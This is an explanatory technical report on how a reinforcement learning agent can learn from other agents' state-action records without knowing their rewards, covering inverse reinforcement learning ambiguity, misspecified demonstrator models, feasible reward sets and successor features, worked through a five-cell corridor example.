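# Learning from other agents' behaviour when their rewards, goals and skill are unknown

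## The problem of learning from agents who are not teaching

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In the textbook version the agent learns alone, but many settings where people would like to use such agents already contain others, human or artificial, pursuing their own goals. Their behaviour carries information about how the environment works and what might be worth doing in it. However, they did not act for the learner's benefit, and a record of their behaviour usually leaves out their goals, rewards and skill.

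*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) formalises this problem as reinforcement learning with no-reward demonstrations. A no-reward demonstration records another agent's states and actions, but not its rewards or goal. The recorded agent is the demonstrator, whether or not it meant to demonstrate anything. The learner is the agent that learns from the record and has a reward of its own.

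The paper's motivating case is driving. A car that is learning to drive can watch the many people it shares the road with. One is heading for the next exit, another likes a long gap in front, and a third is in a hurry. If the car copied any one of them, it would end up at that driver's destination instead of its own. But every driver has to deal with the same lanes, gaps and speeds as the car does. In one of the paper's simulations, the other cars leave a roundabout at random by the first or second exit, while the learner has to take the third. The other cars never demonstrate the learner's whole task, but they all show it how to get onto a roundabout without crashing.

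### Basic terms, in a corridor

A much smaller world, a corridor of five cells numbered 1 to 5, is enough to define the vocabulary. Cell 1 holds a red coin and cell 5 holds a green coin. An agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering a coin's cell collects the coin and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. The corridor is a simplified version of CoinGrid, a 7-by-7 grid with coloured coins on which Filos and colleagues tested their method. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) works through a nearly identical five-cell world with a reward at only one end.

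The state, s, is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. Here it is the cell number. The action, a, is left or right. The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The corridor is deterministic, so going left from cell 3 always leads to cell 2. A policy, π, is an agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

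The reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state. Agents with different objectives have different reward functions. An agent seeking the red coin gets a reward of 1 for stepping from cell 2 into cell 1, and 0 for every other step. An agent seeking the green coin instead gets 1 for stepping from cell 4 into cell 5. States, actions, dynamics and a reward function, together with the discount factor described next, make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a task.

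A reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much more: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. The return is the sum of the rewards after this shrinking:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the corridor, γ = 0.9. An agent that wants the red coin and walks straight to it from cell 3 gets 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, for a return of 0.9. Murphy interprets γ as meaning that the agent acts as if there were a 1 − γ chance (here one in ten) that everything ends at the next step.

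The last term is the action-value function, Q(s, a), also known as the Q-function. It is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. The first step may be a foolish one, and Q puts a price on the foolishness. For an agent that wants the red coin and always goes left after its first step, the values are these:

| Cell | Left first | Right first |
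|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0 |

A wrong step from cell 3 adds two moves, so the value drops from 0.9 to 0.9³, or 0.729. A wrong step from cell 4 ends the episode with the green coin, which is worth nothing to this agent. Anyone with the table could act well by picking the larger number in each row.

A new agent does not have the table, and Q-learning is a classic way to build it from experience. After a step from s to s′ that paid reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate:

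Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves toward this new value. Murphy points out that the steps can come from any source, including the logs of a different system. Other agents' records could therefore serve as training data if their rewards were known, since the rule needs r.

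### What the learner has and what it lacks

In the formal setting of Filos and colleagues the learner has two sets of data. The first, D, holds the no-reward demonstrations. Each is a trajectory

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T; k)

where k is a tag that identifies the agent who produced it. The tag carries no description of that agent. It only lets the learner put together all the trajectories that came from one source. The second set, B, holds the learner's own experience as entries of the form (s, a, s′, r), where r is the reward the learner itself received.

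In the corridor, D might contain "left from 3, left from 2" with the tag k = 1, and "right from 3, right from 4" with the tag k = 2. If the learner's own reward is 1 for the green coin, B might contain (4, right, 5, 1). D does not include any rewards, objectives or measure of skill, where skill means how reliably a demonstrator picks the actions that serve its own objective. Demonstrator 1 may therefore want the red coin, or it may want the green coin and be bad at reaching it.

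The paper grants the learner very little beyond this. The demonstrators have "no incentive to educate" it, and their data may have no bearing on its task at all. The records can arrive in two ways. The learner may watch others while it acts, as on a road, or it may start with a stock of trajectories that somebody collected earlier. In the highway simulation the learner sees the positions and velocities of its own car and the five nearest ones, and at each moment it also sees which of nine possible actions each of those five cars took. (The other cars follow near-optimal scripts, so this is a stand-in for human drivers and a fairly kind one.)

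The learner needs its own rewards as much as it needs the records of other agents' behaviour. Without those rewards, it could not tell which demonstrator, if any, has goals similar to its own.

### Neighbouring problems

Several better-known problems resemble this one, and they differ mostly in what they let the learner assume.

Imitation learning is the oldest of these approaches. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. Cloning scores each state separately, but an agent's actions affect which states it meets next. Murphy therefore warns that even with an excellent expert, a clone that makes few errors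 on the expert's states may make many once it acts for itself. A more basic problem in the present setting is that imitation presumes the demonstrators were doing the learner's task and doing it well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report growing attention to suboptimal experts, with methods that reduce the expert's influence where the data look unreliable. These methods help when the expert is sometimes wrong, but do little when a skilled expert has a different goal from the learner's.

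Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method can then train a policy on that reward. The same survey describes imitation as learning "how" the expert acts and IRL as learning "why". Learning why is much closer to what the learner needs, and the method of Filos and colleagues includes an IRL algorithm. However, IRL usually produces a policy for the demonstrator's objective, which may differ from the learner's. For example, a car going to the harbour may correctly infer that the taxi ahead is going to the airport, but it still needs a policy for reaching the harbour.

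Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed set of other agents' behaviour, and it forbids further interaction with the environment. Unlike cloning, it can learn from poor behaviour, because the rewards in the data show which actions led to high reward. Demonstrations without rewards lack this information. A related family of methods trains on stored data first and then lets the agent practise, which looks more like the present setting. But these methods need reward labels on the stored data too, as Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*.

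Wilcoxson and colleagues study what is probably the closest problem to this one. Their learner has trajectories from the same environment, produced by policies with unknown objectives, and must explore to find its own rewards. It has no labels showing which policy produced which trajectory. They describe the central difficulty as entanglement, meaning that general knowledge of the environment is mixed with behaviour that served a particular task. Recordings of a walking robot, for example, are much more useful for learning how to walk than for learning where to go. They cut the trajectories into short segments, learn reusable pieces of behaviour from them and recombine the pieces. Filos and colleagues make the separation differently, distinguishing the features of the world that all agents share from the value each agent puts on them.

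Some records lack even the actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use "demonstrations" only for data with states and actions, and "observations" for data that show only how the state changed. The difference hardly matters in the corridor, where a move from cell 3 to cell 2 can only have been a step left. It matters more on a road, where a car may slow down because its driver braked or because the hill got steeper. In the setting here, the learner sees the actions.

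Filos and colleagues compare their method with behaviour cloning and with four others, which need only a line each:

- DQN, or deep Q-learning, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It learns from the learner's own rewards and makes no use of the demonstrations.
- DQN with a cloning loss adds a second training target to DQN, the prediction of the other agents' actions.
- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy against a second network, a critic that compares the policy's state-action pairs with the expert's.
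- SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) combines imitation with reinforcement learning and works without rewards.

For tasks with high-dimensional input, such as images, they replace DQN with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another standard method that trains the learner on its own rewards.

### What the approach takes for granted

The approach of Filos and colleagues is based on successor features, which are predictions of how much of each reward-relevant feature an agent will encounter if it follows a given policy. The approach relies on five assumptions, and much of the later work on the problem drops one or another of them.

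1. *Shared dynamics.* All agents act in the same environment, with the same states, actions and transition probabilities. They differ in what they want and how they act, and the world responds to each of them in the same way. A lorry and a motorcycle already strain this premise, because the same push on the brake does different things to them.

2. *Shared reward features.* Every agent's reward is a weighted sum of the same quantities, R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w. The reward features Φ are common to all, and the preference vector w belongs to one agent. In the corridor, Φ could have two entries, one for collecting the red coin and one for collecting the green. An agent with w = (1, 0) wants red, and one with w = (1, −1) wants red and dislikes green. An agent that simply hated standing in cell 4 would not fit until Φ had a third entry. The learner does not know Φ in advance and has to learn it.

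3. *Soft-optimal demonstrators.* A demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q comes from its own objective. Better actions are likelier, though never certain. Put the table's values for cell 3 into this rule (a simplification, since they assume no slips later on) and the agent that wants the red coin goes left about 54% of the time. Make the coin worth 10 instead of 1 and the figure rises to about 85%. The size of w therefore does double duty as a measure of how determinedly the agent pursues its goal. The rule allows for noisy mistakes. It has no room for consistent ones: a demonstrator that wanted red and reliably walked right would look exactly like one that wanted green.

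4. *Known identities.* The tag k is correct, and each tag stands for one preference vector that stays the same over time and across trajectories. A driver who changes destination halfway through the record breaks this premise, and so does a pile of anonymous logs. The tags have a price as well, because the method learns separate successor features for every demonstrator and so grows with their number.

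5. *No strategic reaction.* Filos and colleagues leave out settings in which acting well requires recursive reasoning, where one agent has to think about what another expects it to do. The cars in their simulations share a road with the learner, so this does not rule out every kind of interaction. It rules out two drivers at a merge who each wait to see whether the other will give way, which real traffic contains plenty of.

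## What behaviour reveals about an agent's reward, and what it leaves open

Of the five assumptions above, only soft-optimality connects what a demonstrator wants to what it does. A learner that sees only states and actions has to rely on this assumption to infer the demonstrator's reward. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour even when the assumption is exactly right, and if it is wrong, the learner can infer a reward that the demonstrator never had.

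### The soft-optimal rule

In full, the rule gives the probability of action a in state s as

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it takes the best action almost every time. (The previous section kept β at 1 and let the size of the reward do the same job.) With two actions the rule becomes simpler:

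log [π(left | s) / π(right | s)] = β [Q(s, left) − Q(s, right)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of going left. It depends only on the gap between the two values, multiplied by β.

Q also depends on what the agent does after its first step. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two ways researchers model this, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, even though it will keep making mistakes. A maximum causal entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so its values account for its later randomness. The corridor examples below use Boltzmann rationality because it keeps the arithmetic easy.

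Economists arrived at the same formula separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and point out that economists usually model people as choosing optimally and attribute the randomness to factors the observer can't see, rather than to error. For example, a demonstrator that wants the red coin might step right from cell 3 because there is an unrecorded puddle in cell 2. The step would look clumsy in the data even if the demonstrator were perfectly skilled. So a demonstrator's apparent noise is at best a rough guide to its skill.

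### Different rewards, same behaviour

Adding the same number c to the value of every action in a state doesn't change a soft-optimal agent's behaviour, because the numerator and denominator of the soft-optimal formula both gain a factor of exp(βc), which cancels. For example, an agent that values its two actions in cell 3 at 0.9 and 0.729 behaves exactly like one that values them at 100.9 and 100.729. Since c can be different in each state, behaviour shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state itself is.

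This freedom in the values carries over to the reward. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, with h = 0 wherever the episode ends, and change the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h in the next state. Along a trajectory the extra terms add up to

−h(s₀) + γh(s₁) − γh(s₁) + γ²h(s₂) − γ²h(s₂) + …

All the terms cancel except −h(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The value of every action in a state s therefore falls by the same amount, giving Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s), so behaviour stays the same. The function h is called a potential, and changing the reward in this way is called potential-based shaping.

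For example, set h = 0.5 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. An agent that wants the red coin then also loses 0.5 whenever it leaves cell 3 and gains 0.45 whenever it enters. Going left from cell 3 is worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 and going right is worth 0.229, so the gap is still 0.171. The agent seems to like cell 3, but no one could discover this from any recording of its actions.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy, as does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. They also proved that any other change to the reward can change which policy is optimal in some environment, though a particular environment may allow more changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later worked out the full set of changes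 that preserve the optimal policy for each task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes a proof of the same shaping result for soft-optimal agents. The theorem behind inverse temporal difference learning, which this report covers later, also identifies the reward only up to shaping.

Behaviour also leaves the scale of the reward open, since a larger reward has the same effect on behaviour as a larger β. A careless agent with strong preferences can act exactly like a careful agent with weak ones. Scale doesn't alter the ranking of policies, so a learner can ignore it when it only needs to find the policy that serves the demonstrator best. But scale does matter for measuring the demonstrator's skill or comparing how strongly two agents want something.

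### Four explanations for one left turn

Suppose a demonstrator steps left from cell 3 about 85% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.71. At least four different agents would do that:

| What the demonstrator wants | Value of left | Value of right | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the red coin | 0.9 | 0.729 | 10 |
| Only the red coin, with ten times the reward and ten times the noise | 9 | 7.29 | 1 |
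| Both coins, with green worth 0.9 of red | 0.9 | 0.81 | 19 |
| Only the green coin, but it favours its worse action | 0.729 | 0.9 | −10 |

The agent that likes both coins walks to the nearer one after its first step, so stepping right reduces its reward by only 0.09. It must therefore be almost twice as careful as the red-only agent to go left as often. The learner can interpret the same record as a strong preference with moderate noise or a weak preference with much less noise.

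Recordings from cell 4 would separate some of these agents. The red-only agent steps left from there more than 99.9% of the time, because going right ends the episode with a coin it does not value. The agent that likes both coins goes right about 85% of the time. More varied data generally narrow down the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues cite earlier work in which behaviour from several tasks left less ambiguity than behaviour from one. However, the rows that differ only in scale match in every cell, so no amount of recording can separate them.

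The confused green-seeker is more worrying. It steps left from cell 4 only 87% of the time, so with enough data the learner could tell it from the red-only agent. But the learner could not do this for a slightly different agent, one that hates the red coin and plans against its own interests exactly as well as the red-only agent plans for its own. That agent and the red-only agent would behave identically in every cell and in every other environment.

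### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither the data nor a general preference for simple explanations justifies dismissing the self-defeating agent as far-fetched.

They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy, π = p(R), and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. They assume the observer knows the environment and the policy completely, so watching for longer can't help. For simplicity, they also assume the policy is deterministic. For example, a demonstrator might step left from every cell of the corridor.

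1. *Any reward fits any policy.* For every R there is a planner that produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward altogether. A demonstrator that always steps left could want red, green or nothing at all.

2. *So the observer needs some prior preference among explanations, and simplicity is the natural candidate.* Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

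3. *No explanation is much simpler than the policy itself.* Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra program.

4. *Some absurd explanations are almost exactly that simple.* In one, the agent wants nothing and steps left by reflex. In another, it enjoys every left step for its own sake and looks no further than the present move. In a third, it hates every left step and always picks the action it likes least. A short program can build each of these from the policy.

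5. *Flipping both parts costs almost nothing.* If p and R explain the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that does the opposite of p. The new pair is about as simple as the old one.

6. *The sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.* It has to record which of the agent's actions were mistakes and how large they were, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

If all six hold, an observer that prefers the simplest explanation will favour an absurd one, and even an observer that found the right reward couldn't rule out its opposite. Not knowing the reward can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that if the true reward could be anything, then for any policy an agent follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

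Premise 6 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture. Their evidence mostly concerns people. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human biases would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. This evidence makes the premise plausible for humans, but it is less convincing for a simple artificial agent, whose designer may have written a short planner and a short reward.

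But the flipped explanation doesn't depend on premise 6. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be only slightly more complex. The remaining objection is that program length, the measure of simplicity, depends on the programming language, so somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply by considering only languages in which basic operations such as negation have short programs. This restriction seems reasonable, but they assume it rather than derive it.

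Which of two explanations is true can matter even if they predict exactly the same behaviour, because a learner may act on the preferences it infers. Someone who helps the demonstrator get the red coin benefits it under one explanation and harms it under the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares this with physics, where general relativity and a rival theory with exactly the same predictions would be equally good for making predictions.

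People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, that they could not have learned from observation alone. Soft-optimality is one such assumption. When β is above zero, it excludes the self-defeating agent by definition, so a learner that uses it has not inferred that exclusion from the data.

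### When the assumed model is wrong

Any model a learner assumes of how an agent plans will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are tolerable, assuming unlimited data. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, while their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in that assumption under either standard. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more error. Under the looser standard, the real demonstrator may follow any rule that gives every action some chance and the best action the highest chance. Suppose a demonstrator wants red and takes the better step 85% of the time in every cell, however much is at stake. A learner that assumes β = 10 would infer that the two actions differ in value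 by about 0.17 everywhere. The true difference in cell 4 is 0.81, so the inferred reward is wrong, but it still makes left the best action in every cell. Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on its randomness bonus.

Under these results, a demonstrator's mistakes are harmless, whatever their size, as long as it chooses the best action more often than any other in every state. The guarantee no longer holds if the demonstrator consistently prefers a worse action in even one state.

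Skalse and Abate also found, to their surprise, that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, although researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily. In the corridor, for example, suppose a demonstrator values green at half of red and has a discount factor of 0.5 per step. From cell 4 it goes right, because green now is worth 0.5 and red two steps later is worth 0.25. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 values the delayed red coin at 0.81, so it concludes that green must be worth more than 0.81 of red. If it then plans with its own discount factor, it will take the green coin from cell 4, whereas with the true reward it would go to red.

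The models aren't robust to wrong transition probabilities either. Skalse and Abate add that their standards require an exact match, and that a nearly correct discount will presumably give nearly correct policies, though they did not analyse that case. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding by Hong and colleagues (2023) that with continuous actions, tiny errors in the assumed behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward's parameters. Wrong parameters don't always mean a wrong policy, so the two views may be compatible. Extra knowledge about the reward can also help. If the learner knows that only one transition gives any reward, the discount no longer affects which policy is best.

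The demonstrator's beliefs are another unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer sees the agent's utility, and that the agent chooses optimally and knows the effects of its actions in its familiar environment. They then ask what the agent will do in a new one. Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients who have started taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit all the earlier records but lead to opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the records limit the system's preference for one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8. Because that range includes zero, the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

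### Fixing the reward by convention

The ambiguity from shaping is easy to remove by adding a rule that only one of the equivalent rewards can satisfy. Economists have long done this. In Rust's classic model of when to replace an engine, one action is defined to have zero reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a general version for the maximum causal entropy model, with the noise scale known and set to 1.

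The method starts from an almost trivial solution, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it, log π(a | s). In the corridor, the reward in cell 3 is about −0.17 for left and −1.88 for right. An agent with this reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, and it never needs to look ahead because every state has the same future value. It closely resembles the agent that enjoys left steps for their own sake in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Every other reward that fits the behaviour is a shaped version of this one.

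The analyst then chooses a rule of the form

Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. The weights μ and the target g come from knowledge of the domain. If μ puts all its weight on one action and g is zero, that action pays nothing. The computation has two steps. A classifier first estimates π from the recorded actions. Regression then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)]

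and the reward is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s). There is exactly one solution.

The recovered reward is unique, but it is correct only if the rule is. Suppose the analyst assumes that stepping right always gives zero reward. This is true for an agent that wants only red, so the method can recover its reward. It is false for an agent that wants only green, which gets a reward of 1 for stepping from cell 4 into cell 5. The only reward that fits both this agent's behaviour and the rule gives −0.81 for stepping left from cell 2, −0.171 from cell 3 and −0.19 from cell 4, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes going left, when it actually wants the green coin.

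As long as nothing changes in the corridor, this mistake does no harm. Shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. But suppose somebody rewires the controls so that the "right" action moves the agent left. An agent trained on the recovered reward would keep choosing "right", which the recovered reward doesn't penalise, and end up at the red coin. Recovering the exact reward matters when the dynamics or the discount change, or when somebody wants to interpret the reward itself.

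Many uses don't require knowing the reward exactly. Rawat and Rust describe work that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It used a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16–24%. The recommendations covered mostly the same roads as the trips, which is where shaping matters least.

### Learning the biases from labelled tasks

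Conventions of this kind don't help with systematic mistakes. To handle those, the learner needs evidence about the planner, such as behaviour on tasks whose reward is already known.

According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a differentiable planner, a neural network built to imitate planning, to predict how demonstrators would act given a known reward. They then searched for the reward that would make the trained planner reproduce a new demonstrator's policy. The method worked only in small worlds with a finite set of states.

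Supervised Reward Inference, the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, learns to predict reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. In the main experiments, the training data cover 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. One network turns a set of trajectories into a compact description of the task, and a second uses that description to predict the reward in any state. For a new task, the networks receive only trajectories, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the predicted reward.

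Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predicted reward approaches the average of all the rewards the demonstrator might have, weighted by how plausible each one is given its behaviour. Planning for this average gives the highest expected return achievable given that behaviour. The proof assumes that new demonstrators come from the same population as those in the training data.

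The tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with a score of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for getting no closer than at the start. In one test, the demonstrators only gestured toward where an object should go and never picked it up. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward, while every imitation method scored 0 or less. In another test, the arm circled a point away from the real goal. The method scored 0.93 on a reaching task, compared with 0.96 with the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, it also did at least as well as their trained planner in every condition.

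The method needs many labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score fell to 0.50 in the circling test and to 0.02 on the harder pick-and-place task. When the labelled states left out places that a policy later visited, the predicted reward sometimes had false high points there, which the policy exploited.

These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. In these experiments, the researchers wrote both the rewards and the demonstrators' mistakes. But nobody has a list of the true rewards of ten thousand drivers, and it is hard to see how one would get it without first solving much of the problem of inferring rewards.

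### Keeping every reward that fits

Another option is to return every reward consistent with the behaviour, called the feasible set, rather than a single reward. Research on feasible sets has often relied on an optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their demonstrators share the same true reward, but any of them may pursue it badly. Each has a declared upper limit, ε, on how far its return falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator's shortfall under that reward is within its limit.

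The corridor demonstrator that goes left from cell 3 85% of the time always ends up at the red coin. If it wants only red, its return averages 0.874 against a best possible 0.9, a shortfall of 0.026. If it wants only green, the shortfall is the full 0.9. Assuming a shortfall of at most 0.1 therefore keeps the first explanation and rules out the second. The set of possible rewards is still fairly wide, since green could be worth anything up to about 1.08 times as much as red. This limit replaces the earlier soft-optimality assumption and doesn't require specifying how the demonstrator makes its mistakes.

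Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the rewards that remain, provided that the declared limits never exclude the true reward. The first is that if some demonstrators, or a mixture of them, behave almost optimally, every remaining reward makes the truly optimal policy almost optimal. The second holds even if no demonstrator is good, as long as under every seriously wrong reward some demonstrator would exceed its limit. This requires tight limits, close to the demonstrators' actual shortfalls.

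The experiment behind the second guarantee used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew just one of them. Under the recovered reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all twenty. For a maximum-entropy method that pooled the same data, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method rewarded what the demonstrators usually did, which was to miss the shortcut. A small language model gave a similar result on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators that could each use one of five tools. The learned model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one in 70% of comparisons on average, against 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

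Someone has to supply the limits, however. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, and they list this as a limitation. A later section describes methods for estimating skill from the behaviour itself. The feasible set also always contains useless rewards, such as a constant reward, under which every demonstrator is perfect. To avoid these, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

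Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to the common practice of picking an arbitrary reward from the set and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. Suppose that in the corridor red is worth 1 and green is worth between 0 and 1.08. From cell 3, walking to red gives the demonstrator at most about 0.07 less than the best choice would, while walking to green can give it 0.9 less. A helper that had to pick one of the two walks should walk left to red, even though it doesn't know whether the demonstrator likes green. Lazzati and Metelli point out that if even the safest choice has an unacceptable worst case, the learner needs more data or has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

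## Successor features and reusing other agents' policies

A learner that inferred a demonstrator's reward perfectly would still have a different reward of its own to pursue, so predicting where the demonstrator's policy leads is often more useful than inferring its reward. Successor features express that prediction independently of any agent's preferences, so a learner can use them to work out what another agent's behaviour would be worth under the learner's own reward.

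### Separating what happens from what it is worth

This section starts from the linear reward rule in the first section, R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w, where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. In the corridor, Φ is (1, 0) for the step that collects the red coin, (0, 1) for the one that collects the green coin, and (0, 0) for every other step.

An agent's preferences stay the same throughout an episode, so w factors out of the sum that defines the action value. Writing Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ for the features of successive steps:

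Q(s, a) = E[Φ₀ · w + γΦ₁ · w + γ²Φ₂ · w + …] = E[Φ₀ + γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + …] · w = Ψ(s, a) · w

Each entry of the successor feature vector Ψ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of one reward feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Ψ depends on a policy and w depends on a set of preferences, and the policy and preferences can come from different agents.

If a demonstrator always heads left, the red entries of its Ψ are the action values from the first section's table, and the green entries from cell 3 are zero, so Ψ(3, left) = (0.9, 0) and Ψ(3, right) = (0.729, 0). If a demonstrator always heads right, left and right swap roles, as do red and green, so Ψ(3, left) = (0, 0.729) and Ψ(3, right) = (0, 0.9).

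Nobody has to trace each path to its end to get these numbers, because successor features satisfy a Bellman equation, which splits a long-run total into the current step and everything after it:

Ψ(s, a) = Φ(s, a) + γ E[Ψ(s′, π(s′))]

For the leftward demonstrator, Ψ(2, left) = (1, 0), because that step collects the coin and ends the episode. Going left from cell 3 collects nothing and leads to cell 2, so Ψ(3, left) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The equation for Ψ has the same form as the one for Q, with features in place of rewards, so any method that learns Q from rewards can learn Ψ from features, one entry at a time.

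Successor features describe what a policy does, including its mistakes. A demonstrator that steps left with probability 0.85 in every cell has Ψ(3, left) ≈ (0.86, 0.003) and Ψ(3, right) ≈ (0.56, 0.15). From cell 4 it sometimes reaches the green coin, and the second entry includes those arrivals whether or not the demonstrator wanted the coin.

### From successor states to successor features

The idea began with *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993), which argued that two states are alike to the extent that similar states follow them. Dayan's successor representation describes a state by how often the agent will visit each state from there under a fixed policy, with later visits discounted. For the leftward policy starting in cell 3, the entries are 1 for cell 3, 0.9 for cell 2, 0.81 for cell 1 and 0 for the rest. Dayan showed that an agent can learn this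 representation by temporal difference (TD) learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. In TD learning, an agent corrects each prediction using its own prediction one step later.

A road has too many states for a table of visits to each one, though such a table works in a corridor. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the visits with features. If only a few kinds of event bring a reward, an agent needs to predict only those. In the corridor, two of the six possible steps bring a reward, so two features are enough. Using features also let them work with continuous states and neural networks.

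They studied transfer, which means using what an agent learned on one task to do better on another. They considered a single agent whose tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in w. One of their examples is an animal that values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty. The same mathematics applies when the different preferences belong to different agents, so Filos and colleagues could use it.

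### Choosing among other agents' policies

Now give a learner preferences w = (0.2, 1), so that it likes the green coin and mildly likes the red one. It knows the successor features of both demonstrators. To value their policies by its own preferences, it takes the dot product of each Ψ with w:

| Policy after the first step | Value of left from cell 3 | Value of right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
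| Always left | 0.18 | 0.146 |
| Always right | 0.729 | 0.9 |

The best value for stepping left is 0.729 and the best for stepping right is 0.9, so the learner steps right. This is generalised policy improvement (GPI). For policies numbered k = 1, 2, …, the rule is

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxₖ Ψᵏ(s, a) · w

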